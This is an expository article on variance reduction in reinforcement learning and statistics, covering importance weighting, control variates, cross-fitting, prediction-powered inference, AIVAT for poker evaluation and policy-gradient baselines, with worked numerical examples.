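# Combining unbiased noisy estimates with biased low-variance ones in sequential decisions

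## Noisy returns, learned values and the guarantees at stake

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions. An agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent acts again, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. To improve, the agent needs to estimate how good each action was, and most practical methods use two kinds of estimate. One is the reward that followed the action, which is right on average but varies a great deal from run to run. The other is a learned prediction, usually from a neural network trained on past runs, which is steadier but may be wrong in the same direction every time.

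A language model solving a mathematics problem can be treated as making a sequence of decisions, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train models that write answers of up to 8,000 tokens. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the rule that gives each possible token a probability in each state, which here is the language model itself. The model receives one reward at the end, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

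The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the run. Many methods discount it, multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The agent's goal, in the formulation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Two functions describe how well a policy does:

- V(s), the expected return from state s when the agent follows the policy;
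- Q(s, a), the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

In the mathematics task, V is the chance that a half-written answer will turn out correct. Suppose that chance is 0.40, and a particular next token would raise it to 0.55. Then Q for that token is 0.55, and its advantage, defined as Q minus V, is 0.15. Nobody knows V and Q exactly in a sizable task. Their learned estimates are written V̂ and Q̂.

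### Why observed returns are noisy

The bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value. Its variance measures how much it scatters around its expected value from one dataset to the next. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, equals the squared bias plus the variance, so accepting a small bias can lower the error if it greatly reduces the variance. A consistent estimate converges to the true value as the data grow, even if it is biased at every finite sample size.

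An observed return is an unbiased estimate of the value, because the value is defined as the mean return. However, its variance is high because it adds up random rewards over the entire run, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. If each of 100 steps independently gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, each reward has variance 0.24 and the return has variance 24. The variance is often higher in sequential tasks, because an early chance event affects everything after it. If a single draw determined all 100 rewards, the variance would be 2,400.

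Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, state the general rule that the variance of a return is a sum over steps, with two nonnegative terms per step. One term comes from randomness in the environment's rewards and next states, and the other from the policy's random choice among actions with different Q values. A longer task need not have a noisier return, because a later reward can sometimes cancel an earlier one, but this requires a special arrangement of rewards.

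Discounting limits the growth in variance. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) decomposes the variance and multiplies the noise from t steps ahead by γ^(2t), which is about 0.13 for γ = 0.99 and t = 100. The limit can still be high. For rewards between −1 and 1, *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) bounds the variance by 1/(1 − γ)² divided by the number of runs averaged. For a single run, this bound is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

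Variance doesn't grow this way in the mathematics task, since a return of 0 or 1 never has a variance above 0.25. But long answers still make it hard to measure the effect of any one token, because the single result reflects thousands of token choices and each has a tiny effect. If a token changes the chance of success by 0.01, and that chance is near one half, the model must complete about 2,500 answers from that point before the standard error of their average falls to 0.01.

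### Judging a policy from another policy's data

The noise gets much worse when the policy that collected the data (the behaviour policy) differs from the one being evaluated (the target policy). Such a mismatch is sometimes unavoidable. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point to robotics and medicine, where trying out an unproven policy may be expensive, risky or unethical.

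Importance weighting corrects the mismatch by multiplying each observed outcome by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. This gives more weight to outcomes that the behaviour policy produces less often than the target policy would, so the average is correct in expectation.

Suppose a single decision has two actions, A and B. The behaviour policy plays B one time in ten, and the target policy always plays B. B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so the target policy's true value is 0.6. Every record of A gets weight 0, and every record of B gets weight 1/0.1 = 10. A record contributes 10 if the behaviour policy played B and the reward was 1, which has probability 0.06, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, which equals the true value. The mean of the square is 100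 × 0.06 = 6, so the variance is 6 − 0.36 = 5.64 per sample. Playing B directly would give a variance of 0.24, more than twenty times smaller.

An error formula in the survey by Yin and colleagues splits the 5.64 into two parts. B's random payout, magnified by the weight, contributes 2.40. The other 3.24 comes from the behaviour policy's random choice of action, and would remain even if B paid exactly 0.6 every time. A good model of the rewards can in principle remove the second part but not the first.

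The method requires the behaviour policy to give some probability, preferably not a very small one, to every action that the target policy might take. If the behaviour policy played B one time in a hundred, the variance would be 59.64. Its probabilities must also be known. Analysts often have to estimate them, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that this makes the weighted estimate biased. An analyst who believed that the behaviour policy played B 12% of the time would use a weight of 8.33 and get 0.5 on average.

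A common variant divides by the total weight instead of the number of records. In the two-action case, this means averaging the payouts of B alone, and the variance drops to about 2.4 divided by the number of samples. Jiang and Li describe this variant as biased but consistent. The bias arises here because 20 samples have a 12% chance of containing no B, in which case an arbitrary number, such as 0, replaces the missing average. That chance approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

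### Weights that multiply

The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. Zhang and colleagues show that if the per-step weights are independent, the variance of the product is (1 + χ₁²)(1 + χ₂²)⋯(1 + χ_H²) − 1, where H is the number of steps (the horizon) and χₜ² measures how far the two policies differ at step t. For the choice between A and B, χ² is 9, so over H such choices the variance of the weight is 10^H − 1.

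With six decisions, only one run in a million consists entirely of B, and that run gets a weight of one million. An analyst with 1,000 runs will almost certainly have no such run, so the estimate will be exactly 0. About one time in a thousand, such a run does turn up, and the estimate is in the thousands, against a true value of 3.6. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all possible datasets is correct, but it is useless in practice.

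The growth does not require such a large gap between the policies. In an example that Yin and colleagues take from earlier work, an agent moves left or right around a ring of states, and the two policies prefer opposite directions. If each policy chooses its preferred direction with probability 0.9, the variance of the weight is 8.11^H − 1, which exceeds a billion after ten steps. Even nearly identical policies produce a high variance if the sequence is long enough. With a χ² of 0.001 per token, the same formula gives a variance of about 3,000 over 8,000 tokens, and with 0.01 the variance has 35 digits.

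Language-model training routinely produces such gaps. According to *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), they arise because the model has changed since it wrote the answers it is learning from, or because the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. *VESPO* concludes that plain importance weighting of whole answers is impractical.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave the problem its usual name. It often helps to weight each reward only by the steps up to that reward, since later actions cannot have caused it. However, *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can still grow as fast as 2^H, and that dividing by the total weight can still require on the order of 2^H runs. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional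 Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) constructs a two-step task in which weighting each reward this way raises the variance from 0.12 to about 0.24, but also finds conditions under which it reduces exponential growth to quadratic.

Yin and colleagues report that the exponential scaling is unavoidable for tasks with very many states unless further assumptions are made. The estimators that avoid it in examples like the ring all rely on value functions that are easy to estimate. This is the strongest reason to use a learned value.

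### A steady figure that is wrong

The simplest way to use a learned value is to report it, which is called the plug-in estimate or the direct method. Suppose the learned value of B is 0.5, perhaps because the training data had few records of B, or because the model is too simple to fit both actions well. The plug-in estimate for the target policy is 0.5, with a bias of −0.1. If nobody refits the model, the estimate has no variance, and its mean squared error stays at 0.01 however many records come in. The mean squared error of the weighted estimate is 5.64 divided by the number of samples.

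| Samples | Mean squared error, weighted | Mean squared error, plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0564 | 0.01 |
| 564 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.000564 | 0.01 |

The plug-in estimate is better than the unbiased one up to about 564 samples. With 100 samples, it is better by a factor of more than five.

Drawing up this table requires knowing the true value, and an analyst who knew that the bias was −0.1 would just add 0.1. Jiang and Li regard the difficulty of quantifying bias from data as the main weakness of regression-based estimates, because it leaves no way to tell how far to trust the result. The weighted estimate could in principle expose the error, but at 564 samples its standard error is also 0.1, and a gap of one standard error is very weak evidence. The gap reaches two standard errors only at about 2,250 samples. Between these sample sizes, the plug-in estimate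 is the worse of the two, but the data cannot yet show it.

The weighted estimate at least allows a valid confidence interval. Jiang and Li use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of the individual terms, here 0 to 10. At 564 samples it gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.57, which is too wide to be of much use. The usual normal approximation gives about plus or minus 0.2. An interval computed from the scatter of the plug-in estimate would have zero width and never contain the true value.

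### What a learned value can put at risk

Mean squared error is one standard among several. Many algorithms come with a proven guarantee, and a learned value that lowers the average error may or may not leave the proof standing. The guarantees in question are these:

- An unbiased estimate equals the true value on average, however poor the learned value is.
- A valid 95% confidence interval contains the true value in at least 95% of the datasets that could have arisen.
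- A convergence result for a learning method ensures that its updates settle on the right value function, or on a policy that no small change would improve.
- A regret bound limits the loss that an algorithm suffers beyond that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.
- An exploitability bound limits how much opponents could gain by responding optimally to a strategy, a quantity that is zero at equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.
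- A worst-case cost ratio limits an algorithm's cost, on every possible input, to a fixed multiple of what a planner with full knowledge of the future would have paid.

Whether any of these survives when a method combines the two sources depends largely on whether the method replaces data with the learned value or uses data to correct it. The plug-in estimate uses 0.5 in place of the data, so it would stay at 0.5 even with a million records of B. An algorithm can instead start from 0.5 and add a weighted average of its errors on the records of B. A wrong learned value then adds some variance, but the mean of the estimate stays at 0.6.

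## Control variates and the condition that keeps them unbiased

A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that tends to rise and fall with a noisy estimate. If the control variate comes out above its mean, the estimate has probably come out too high as well, so the analyst lowers it. Call the noisy, unbiased estimate X and the control variate Y. The corrected estimate is

X − c(Y − E[Y]),

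where E[Y] is the mean of Y and c is a constant that sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets averages zero, so the corrected estimate has the same mean as X for every c. Its variance is

Var(X) − 2c Cov(X, Y) + c² Var(Y).

This expression is smallest at c = Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y), the slope of a regression of X on Y. At that value the remaining variance is (1 − ρ²)Var(X), where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, and removing nine tenths requires a correlation of about 0.95. Any c between zero and twice the best value lowers the variance, and any c outside that range raises it.

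When data are too scarce to estimate the best c, a common choice is c = 1. The variance is then Var(X − Y), which is small if Y is close to X, as Cheng, Yan and Boots (2019) note in *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods*. A learned value is useful here because it supplies a Y that resembles the outcome.

### A bad guess costs precision

In the example with actions A and B, X is the weighted reward, with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 5.64. The control variate is the importance weight times the learned value of 0.5. The weight is 10 for one record in ten and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1, and the control variate has a mean of 0.5. With c = 1, each record contributes

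0.5 + weight × (reward − 0.5).

A record of A contributes 0.5, because its weight is zero. A record of B contributes 5.5 if the reward was 1 and −4.5 if it was 0. These three cases have probabilities 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, so the mean is 0.45 + 0.33 − 0.18 = 0.6, as before. The variance is 2.49, less than half its previous value.

For a general learned value q, the variance is 2.40 + 9(q − 0.6)². The 2.40 is the part due to B's random payout.

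| Learned value of B | Mean of the corrected estimate | Variance per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.6 | 5.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.49 |
| 0.6 (the truth) | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 5.64 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 20.04 |

A learned value of 2 must be wrong, since B's reward never exceeds 1. The plug-in estimate would be off by 1.4. The corrected estimate still averages 0.6, the true mean, but it needs about 3.6 times as many samples as plain weighting to reach the same precision.

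With the more sensible guess of 0.5, the corrected estimate outperforms the plug-in estimate after about 249 samples, compared with 564 for plain weighting. But the Hoeffding interval is no narrower, because the terms now range from −4.5 to 5.5, which is still a width of 10.

### Fixed before the noise

The estimate stays unbiased only if the term in brackets averages zero. The learned value can depend on anything in the past, but it must be fixed before the noise it is meant to cancel is drawn. The analyst must also know the control variate's mean over that noise, or have an unbiased estimate of it.

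Let F be everything settled before the noise occurs. Y may depend on F and on the noise, but c may depend only on F. If the analyst subtracts E[Y | F] from Y, the correction has mean zero given F, and therefore mean zero overall, whether or not Y is accurate.

If the weight's mean is wrong, the corrected estimate's bias depends on how accurate the learned value is. For example, if an analyst estimates the behaviour policy's probability of B as 12% when it is 10%, the weight is 8.33 and its mean is 0.83 instead of the assumed 1. The corrected estimate then averages 0.583 with a learned value of 0.5, which is fairly close to the true value, but 0.833 with a learned value of 2.

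Breaking the timing requirement can do more harm, and it is easy to do by accident. Suppose each record concerns a different customer, and a regression predicts B's reward from the customer's details. The regression is so flexible that it memorises its training data. It returns the exact reward for any customer whose reward from B is in that data, and 0.5 for everyone else.

If the analyst corrects this regression with the records that trained it, every error on the records of B is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the average prediction. The regression predicts a memorised reward, averaging 0.6, for one customer in ten and 0.5 for the other nine, so the estimate averages 0.51. Most of the plug-in bias has returned, and more data will not remove it. The estimate also looks very precise. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.0016 and a 95% interval runs from about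 0.507 to 0.513.

### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

The simplest repair is sample splitting, which fits the regression on one half of the records and computes the correction on the other half. For the new customers, the regression predicts 0.5 and the average weighted error is 0.1, so the estimate again averages 0.6. However, only half of the records contribute to the correction, which doubles its variance.

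Cross-fitting recovers most of this loss. The analyst divides the records into several groups, or folds, typically five or ten according to *MEC* (2026), and predicts the outcomes in each fold with a model fitted on all the others. Every record then helps to correct a model that was fitted without it and to fit the models for the other folds. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) recommends this over a single split because it uses the data more efficiently.

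Estimating the coefficient c on the same data also breaks the rule, but much more mildly. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting bias at order 1/n for n samples. The standard error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison.

In the choice between A and B, if the weight alone is the control variate, c replaces the learned value. The regression slope and the corrected estimate then both equal the average observed payout of B. This is the slightly biased variant that divides by the total weight. Reusing data to fit one number adds little bias, whereas the memorising regression in effect fitted a separate number for every record.

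### Prediction-powered inference

In the two-action case, the mean of the control variate follows from known probabilities. Often nobody can calculate the mean, but many cases are available for estimating it. A researcher might have satellite images of 10,000 plots of land and ground measurements for only 100 of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this situation and demonstrated it on data from fields including astronomy, genomics and ecology. For estimating a mean, the method adds two averages:

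(average prediction over all N cases) + (average of outcome minus prediction over the n labelled cases).

The estimate is the average prediction over all N cases plus the average of outcome − prediction over the n labelled cases, whose true outcomes are known. The first average is precise because N is large, and the second removes its bias. The variance of the estimate is roughly Var(prediction)/N + Var(outcome − prediction)/n. Suppose the outcome has variance 1, of which the predictions account for 0.8 and the errors for 0.2. With 10,000 cases and 100 labels, the variance of the estimate is 0.8/10,000 + 0.2/100 = 0.00208. Using the labelled cases alone would give 0.01, almost five times as much.

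Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that the correction is unbiased for any fixed predictor when the labelled cases are a random sample. They also show that the estimate reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound if the predictor gives the true average outcome for every set of case details. This bound is the lowest large-sample variance a well-behaved estimator can have without further assumptions about the data.

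The predictor usually has to be learned, often from the same scarce labels. Lee and Kim tested this case on simulated data in which the outcome followed a complicated curve plus noise. The table gives their results for 500 cases with 50 labels, over 10,000 repetitions. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true mean.

| Method | Interval length, periodic curve | Coverage | Interval length, tilted curve | Coverage |
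|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the labelled cases | 2.30 | 94.7% | 0.88 | 94.2% |
| Fixed predictor: the true curve | 0.90 | 94.8% | 0.59 | 94.8% |
| Fixed predictor: a crude step | 2.43 | 94.6% | 1.03 | 95.1% |
| Learned predictor, labels reused | 0.83 | 57.9% | 0.53 | 41.8% |
| Learned predictor, cross-fitted | 1.97 | 91.7% | 1.77 | 91.3% |

The crude step function predicted poorly, and using it made the intervals longer than ignoring it would have, but they still contained the truth about 95% of the time. Reusing the labels gave the shortest intervals, but roughly half of them missed the truth. The estimates had almost no bias, unlike with the memorised customers. The intervals failed because the model's errors were much smaller on its training labels than elsewhere.

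Cross-fitting restored most of the coverage, and with 150 labels coverage reached about 95% on both curves. With 50 labels on the tilted curve, however, the cross-fitted intervals were twice as long as those from the plain average of the labelled cases, and the typical error was more than twice as large. Fifty labels were too few to learn that curve, and cross-fitting does not make a bad predictor helpful, even though its correction is valid. Lee and Kim's own figures therefore contradict their conclusion that cross-fitting consistently beats the plain average.

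### AI predictions in randomised experiments

Arbour and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, to predict responses in two survey experiments, each with 600 participants. The experiments tested whether people are more likely to choose organ donation or green energy when it is the default option. The researchers gave the model a long profile of each participant, drawn from earlier survey answers, but did not train it on the experiments' outcomes or show it any of them.

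The predictions' correlation with the real answers was only about 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. With c = 1, as in basic prediction-powered inference, the correction raised the variance by 36% and 8%, respectively. By the variance formula, c = 1 lowers the variance only if the best coefficient is above one half. Estimating c by ordinary regression instead lowered the variance by 2.1% and 13.7%. Arbour and colleagues recommend regression because, in large samples, it does not raise the variance even if the predictions are useless.

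They also treated the predictions as data, filling in how each participant would have answered under the other default. For green energy, this gave an effect of −0.20, where the real answers gave +0.25. For organ donation, it gave −0.28, where the real answers gave +0.04. In both experiments, the standard error was smaller than with the real data, so the wrong estimate also looked more certain.

Correct use also brought only modest gains in an experiment on an online platform. With a sample of 5,000 users, the model's predictions cut the variance by 1.3%, each user's behaviour before the experiment cut it by 15.5%, and the two together cut it by 16.4%. A language model that has no access to the outcomes meets the timing requirement without cross-fitting, but Arbour and colleagues warn that a researcher can still violate it by adjusting the prompt until the results look good.

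### Corrections along a trajectory

In a sequential task, many random events contribute to the outcome, and each can have its own control variate. Cheng and colleagues explain why these corrections do not interfere with each other. They divide the variance of a run, in order, into one part per random event. A correction that uses only the event and the history before it changes only that event's part, so the reductions add up. The analyst must know the probabilities of every event that gets a correction. An agent normally knows its own policy but not the workings of its environment, which limits the events it can correct for.

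Poker is an unusually favourable case, because the probabilities of the cards are known as well. It also takes a very large number of hands to tell skill from luck. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Professionals consider that margin huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

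Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, designed an estimator for such matches. The name stands for action-informed value assessment tool. It starts from a value function that estimates a player's expected winnings in each situation. At every random event with known probabilities, it adds

(average estimated value over everything that could have happened) − (estimated value after what did happen).

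Suppose the next card has a one-quarter chance of helping a player, who is estimated to win 3 chips if it helps and lose 1 chip if it doesn't, for an average of zero. AIVAT subtracts 3 chips from the player's result if the card helps and adds 1 if it doesn't, so the correction averages ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 1 = 0. It would still average zero if the estimates were wrong, because the correction is the average of the estimates minus the estimate for the card dealt.

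An earlier method, MIVAT, made this correction only for cards. Good poker players also randomise their decisions, for example by bluffing some of the time. AIVAT corrects for both cards and the decisions of any player whose strategy is known, usually the computer program. It does not correct for human opponents' decisions, because nobody knows their probabilities.

AIVAT also averages over the private cards that the program could have held, given how it played. The opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the program held, so the opponent's unknown probabilities cancel out.

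With exact values and full knowledge of every strategy, the corrections would make every hand give the same number. Burch and colleagues came close to this in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, when two copies of a near-optimal strategy played each other and the standard deviation per game fell from 3.5 chips to 0.004. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the value function was a poor match, and AIVAT lowered the standard deviation only from 5.8 to 1.8. Correcting for just the cards and the near-optimal player's decisions instead lowered it to 1.4, presumably because the value estimates were misleading at the random player's decisions.

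The more realistic test was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, over a million hands with one player's strategy known:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 |
| MIVAT (cards only) | 21.29 |
| MIVAT plus averaging over private cards | 16.07 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 |

The standard deviation fell by a factor of 3.2. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the same precision requires about a tenth as many hands. With the scatter measured in this test, Claudico's loss would be about two standard errors from zero by counting chips and about six with AIVAT. The value function was crude because it came from a simplified game that could not distinguish most card situations.

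Researchers now use AIVAT to evaluate language models that play poker. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that it reduces variance about thirtyfold, so 5,000 hands with AIVAT give about as precise an estimate as 150,000 without it. Playing 150,000 hands would cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each configuration tested.

AIVAT is proven unbiased for any value function, but choosing the function after seeing the hands can badly distort the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 published hands played by the program Pluribus against professionals and fitted a value function to minimise the variance of the corrected results on those same hands. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, about twenty times what poker players consider an immense win rate. This is impossible, because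 one player's winnings are another's losses. By fitting other value functions, Kim and Sandholm could also make any of the players appear to have won or lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ in every case. They conclude that evaluators should fix the value function before they see the data.

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, prove that a weaker rule is enough. The value function for each hand may learn from all earlier hands, provided it uses nothing from the current one. The evaluator must also know the probabilities at each corrected event and decide whether to correct it before seeing the outcome. Under these conditions, the value function can improve during a match while every corrected result stays unbiased.

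Li and colleagues combined AIVAT with confidence intervals that stay valid even if an evaluator checks them after every hand and stops at any time. They tested it on 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents, where AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. Measuring a win rate to within one big blind took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction. The 74-fold figure relies on an interval that is valid only for large samples. In resampling tests, that interval's false-positive rate on the corrected results averaged 12.4%, against a nominal 5%.

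Li and colleagues also tried an interval that is exact at every sample size, but it gave a saving of only a factor of 1.37. However small the variance is, the interval's width cannot fall below a limit set by the largest possible result of a hand. Corrections can raise that maximum. In Leduc hold'em, nobody can win or lose more than 13 chips in a game, but the proven bound on a corrected result is 117. For no-limit hold'em, Li and colleagues had no proven bound on the corrected results and used the players' starting stack of 200 big blinds instead, so even the factor of 1.37 does not come with an exact guarantee.

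## State and action baselines in policy-gradient learning

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. The agent estimates this direction from the actions it sampled, so noise in the returns carries over into the estimate. Practitioners usually reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the return. The baseline acts as a control variate whose mean the agent can compute exactly from its policy's probabilities.

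### The score-function gradient

Take a single decision first. A policy with parameters θ plays action a with probability π(a), and the action pays r(a). The expected reward is the sum of π(a) r(a) over all actions, and its gradient is

∇J = Σₐ r(a) ∇π(a).

The agent cannot compute this sum, because it doesn't know what the untried actions would have paid. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), so

∇J = Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)].

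The policy gradient is an average over the actions that the policy plays, so the agent can estimate it without bias by playing one action a and multiplying its reward by ∇log π(a). This factor, called the score, is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely.

In a task with many steps, each step contributes its score times the return that followed. This gives the REINFORCE estimate,

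Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Gₜ is the discounted return from step t. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on θ, so the agent doesn't need to know them.

Now subtract from each return a baseline b(s), which may depend on the state but not on the action. In state s, the subtracted term averages

E[b(s) ∇log π(a|s)] = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. The proof assumes nothing about the accuracy of b(s). It does require the agent to settle b(s) before drawing the action, which is the timing requirement for any control variate.

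Suppose two equally likely actions give rewards of 11 and 10. The policy stores one number per action, its logit, and gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to that number (a softmax). The score for the first action's logit is 0.5 when the agent takes that action and −0.5 when it takes the other.

| Baseline | Estimate after a reward of 11 | Estimate after a reward of 10 | Mean | Variance |
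|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.56 |
| 8 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the gradient estimate has the wrong sign half the time. A baseline of 8 is lower than every action's reward, but it still removes 94% of the variance. The variance with baseline b is 0.25(b − 10.5)², so a baseline increases the variance only if it is below 0 or above 21.

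### The baseline with the least variance

In this example the best baseline equals V, the policy's average reward, but this is not true in general. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the baseline that minimises the variance:

b*(s) = E[‖∇log π(a|s)‖² Q(s, a)] / E[‖∇log π(a|s)‖²].

The state baseline that minimizes variance is an average of the action values, weighted by each action's probability times its squared score. The gradient estimate multiplies each error in the baseline by the score, so errors matter most for actions with large scores. Under a softmax, these are usually the rare actions.

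Suppose the policy now plays the action that pays 11 90% of the time. V is then 10.9, but b* is 10.1 because the score for the first logit is 0.1 after the common action and −0.9 after the rare one. With b* as the baseline, the estimate is 0.09 after either action, so its variance is zero. With V, the estimate is 0.01 after the common action and 0.81 after the rare one, and its variance is 0.058. The variance without a baseline is 9.18, so V still removes more than 99% of it.

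Greensmith and colleagues also showed that using a baseline b instead of the optimal baseline b* increases the variance by the average of ‖∇log π‖² (b − b*)². Among constant baselines, they found the average value to be a good choice if the squared score ‖∇log π‖² and the value are nearly independent. In a three-state task with exact values, this baseline reduced the error of the gradient estimate, and the optimal baseline reduced it further.

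*Coordinate-wise Control Variates for Deep Policy Gradients* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2021) measures the difference for a neural network controlling a simulated two-legged walker. It compares several baselines under a fixed policy, some of them refitted on 100,000 new time steps.

| Baseline | Variance of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 33,355 |
| Value function learned during training | 34.8 |
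| Value function, refitted | 22.3 |
| Variance-minimising baseline, refitted | 21.9 |
| Separate baseline for each network layer, refitted | 21.4 |
| Separate baseline for each parameter, refitted | 21.3 |

The ordinary value function V cut the variance by a factor of about 960. Refitting it removed another 36%. Switching from the refitted value function to the variance-minimising baseline b* removed only 2%, and the confidence intervals for those two overlap. For this walker, a poor fit added far more variance than fitting V instead of b*.

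### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline for the state alone cannot match the different values of different actions. Around 2017, several groups tried to reduce the variance further with a baseline φ(s, a) that also depends on the action. The subtracted term then no longer averages zero, so the estimate needs an extra term to restore the mean:

(return − φ(s, a)) ∇log π(a|s) + ∇E[φ(s, a)],

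where the expectation is over the policy's actions in state s.

In the example with equal probabilities, suppose φ is 12 for the action with reward 11, and 10 for the action with reward 10. The score term is then −0.5 or 0, averaging −0.25. The extra term is 0.25 × (12 − 10) = 0.5, so the total still averages 0.25. If φ equaled the reward for each action, the score term would always be zero and the extra term would supply the whole gradient.

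With a few discrete actions, the agent can compute the extra term by summing over them. It can't do this with continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. Q-Prop, a method by Gu and colleagues, uses a baseline that is linear in the action, so its average follows from the policy's mean action. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Action-Dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity*, allowed nonlinear baselines by writing the action as a function of the policy's parameters and independent random noise, for example a mean plus scaled noise. The chain rule then shows how the baseline φ changes when the parameters change the action.

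Liu and colleagues contrast their estimate with deep deterministic policy gradient, which puts a learned Q̂ directly into the gradient formula, so errors in Q̂ can bias it heavily. In their own formula, the term containing the score uses observed returns to correct these errors. They report large reductions in variance and faster learning.

### The Mirage study

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much variance such a baseline could remove even if it were perfect. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts:

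- the trajectory part, from observing only one of the many futures that could follow an action;
- the action part, from trying only one action in each state;
- the state part, from visiting a limited number of states.

The baseline affects only the action part. A perfect action-dependent baseline reduces that part to zero, so it can improve on a state baseline by at most the action part that the state baseline leaves. For example, if the policy plays one action nine times in ten and each payout also has random noise with variance 4, the trajectory part is 0.36 and the action part with V as the baseline is 0.058. A perfect action-dependent baseline would therefore lower the total by only 14%.

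Tucker and colleagues first measured the parts of the variance on a linear-quadratic task, in which a point moves in two dimensions for 100 steps under linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Such tasks have exact formulas for V and Q. Without a baseline, the action part was by far the largest. Using V as a state baseline made it much smaller than the trajectory part, so an action-dependent baseline could remove little more.

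They then measured Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot, while training it with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. When the estimate used full discounted returns, the trajectory part again made up most of the variance. Generalized advantage estimation, which replaces part of the return with learned values, made the trajectory part smaller, so an exact action-dependent baseline would have helped. However, the learned one gave about the same variance as a learned state baseline, and both were much worse than the exact versions. Results were similar on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

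These measurements did not fit the gains that earlier papers had reported, so Tucker and colleagues examined the published code. They found several explanations.

The Q-Prop code normalised the errors in the score term, subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their batch standard deviation, but did not rescale the extra term. In the example with φ equal to 12 and 10, the errors of −1 and 0 would become −1 and 1. The score term would then average −0.5, and adding the extra term of 0.5 would give a gradient of 0 instead of 0.25. When Tucker and colleagues rescaled both terms, Q-Prop performed about as well as TRPO on Humanoid and HalfCheetah, whereas the biased version had outperformed both.

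Liu and colleagues reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but the method they compared against used an undertrained value function and had no separate state baseline. Adding a state baseline to that method reduced its variance by a comparable amount.

The code by Liu and colleagues also fitted the baseline to the current batch before using it on that batch, which biases the gradient estimate. With a flexible enough network, this could remove the learning signal entirely. Liu and colleagues had described this bias as often negligible and avoidable by fitting on the previous batch. In tests by Tucker and colleagues, the biased version did best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah. With the bias removed, action-dependent and state baselines performed equally well.

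A third codebase, the continuous-control code for a method called LAX, also contained errors. It measured the variance of an estimate that neither of the compared methods used, and it gave LAX a different advantage estimate from its competitor's. After corrections, LAX showed no improvement over a state baseline.

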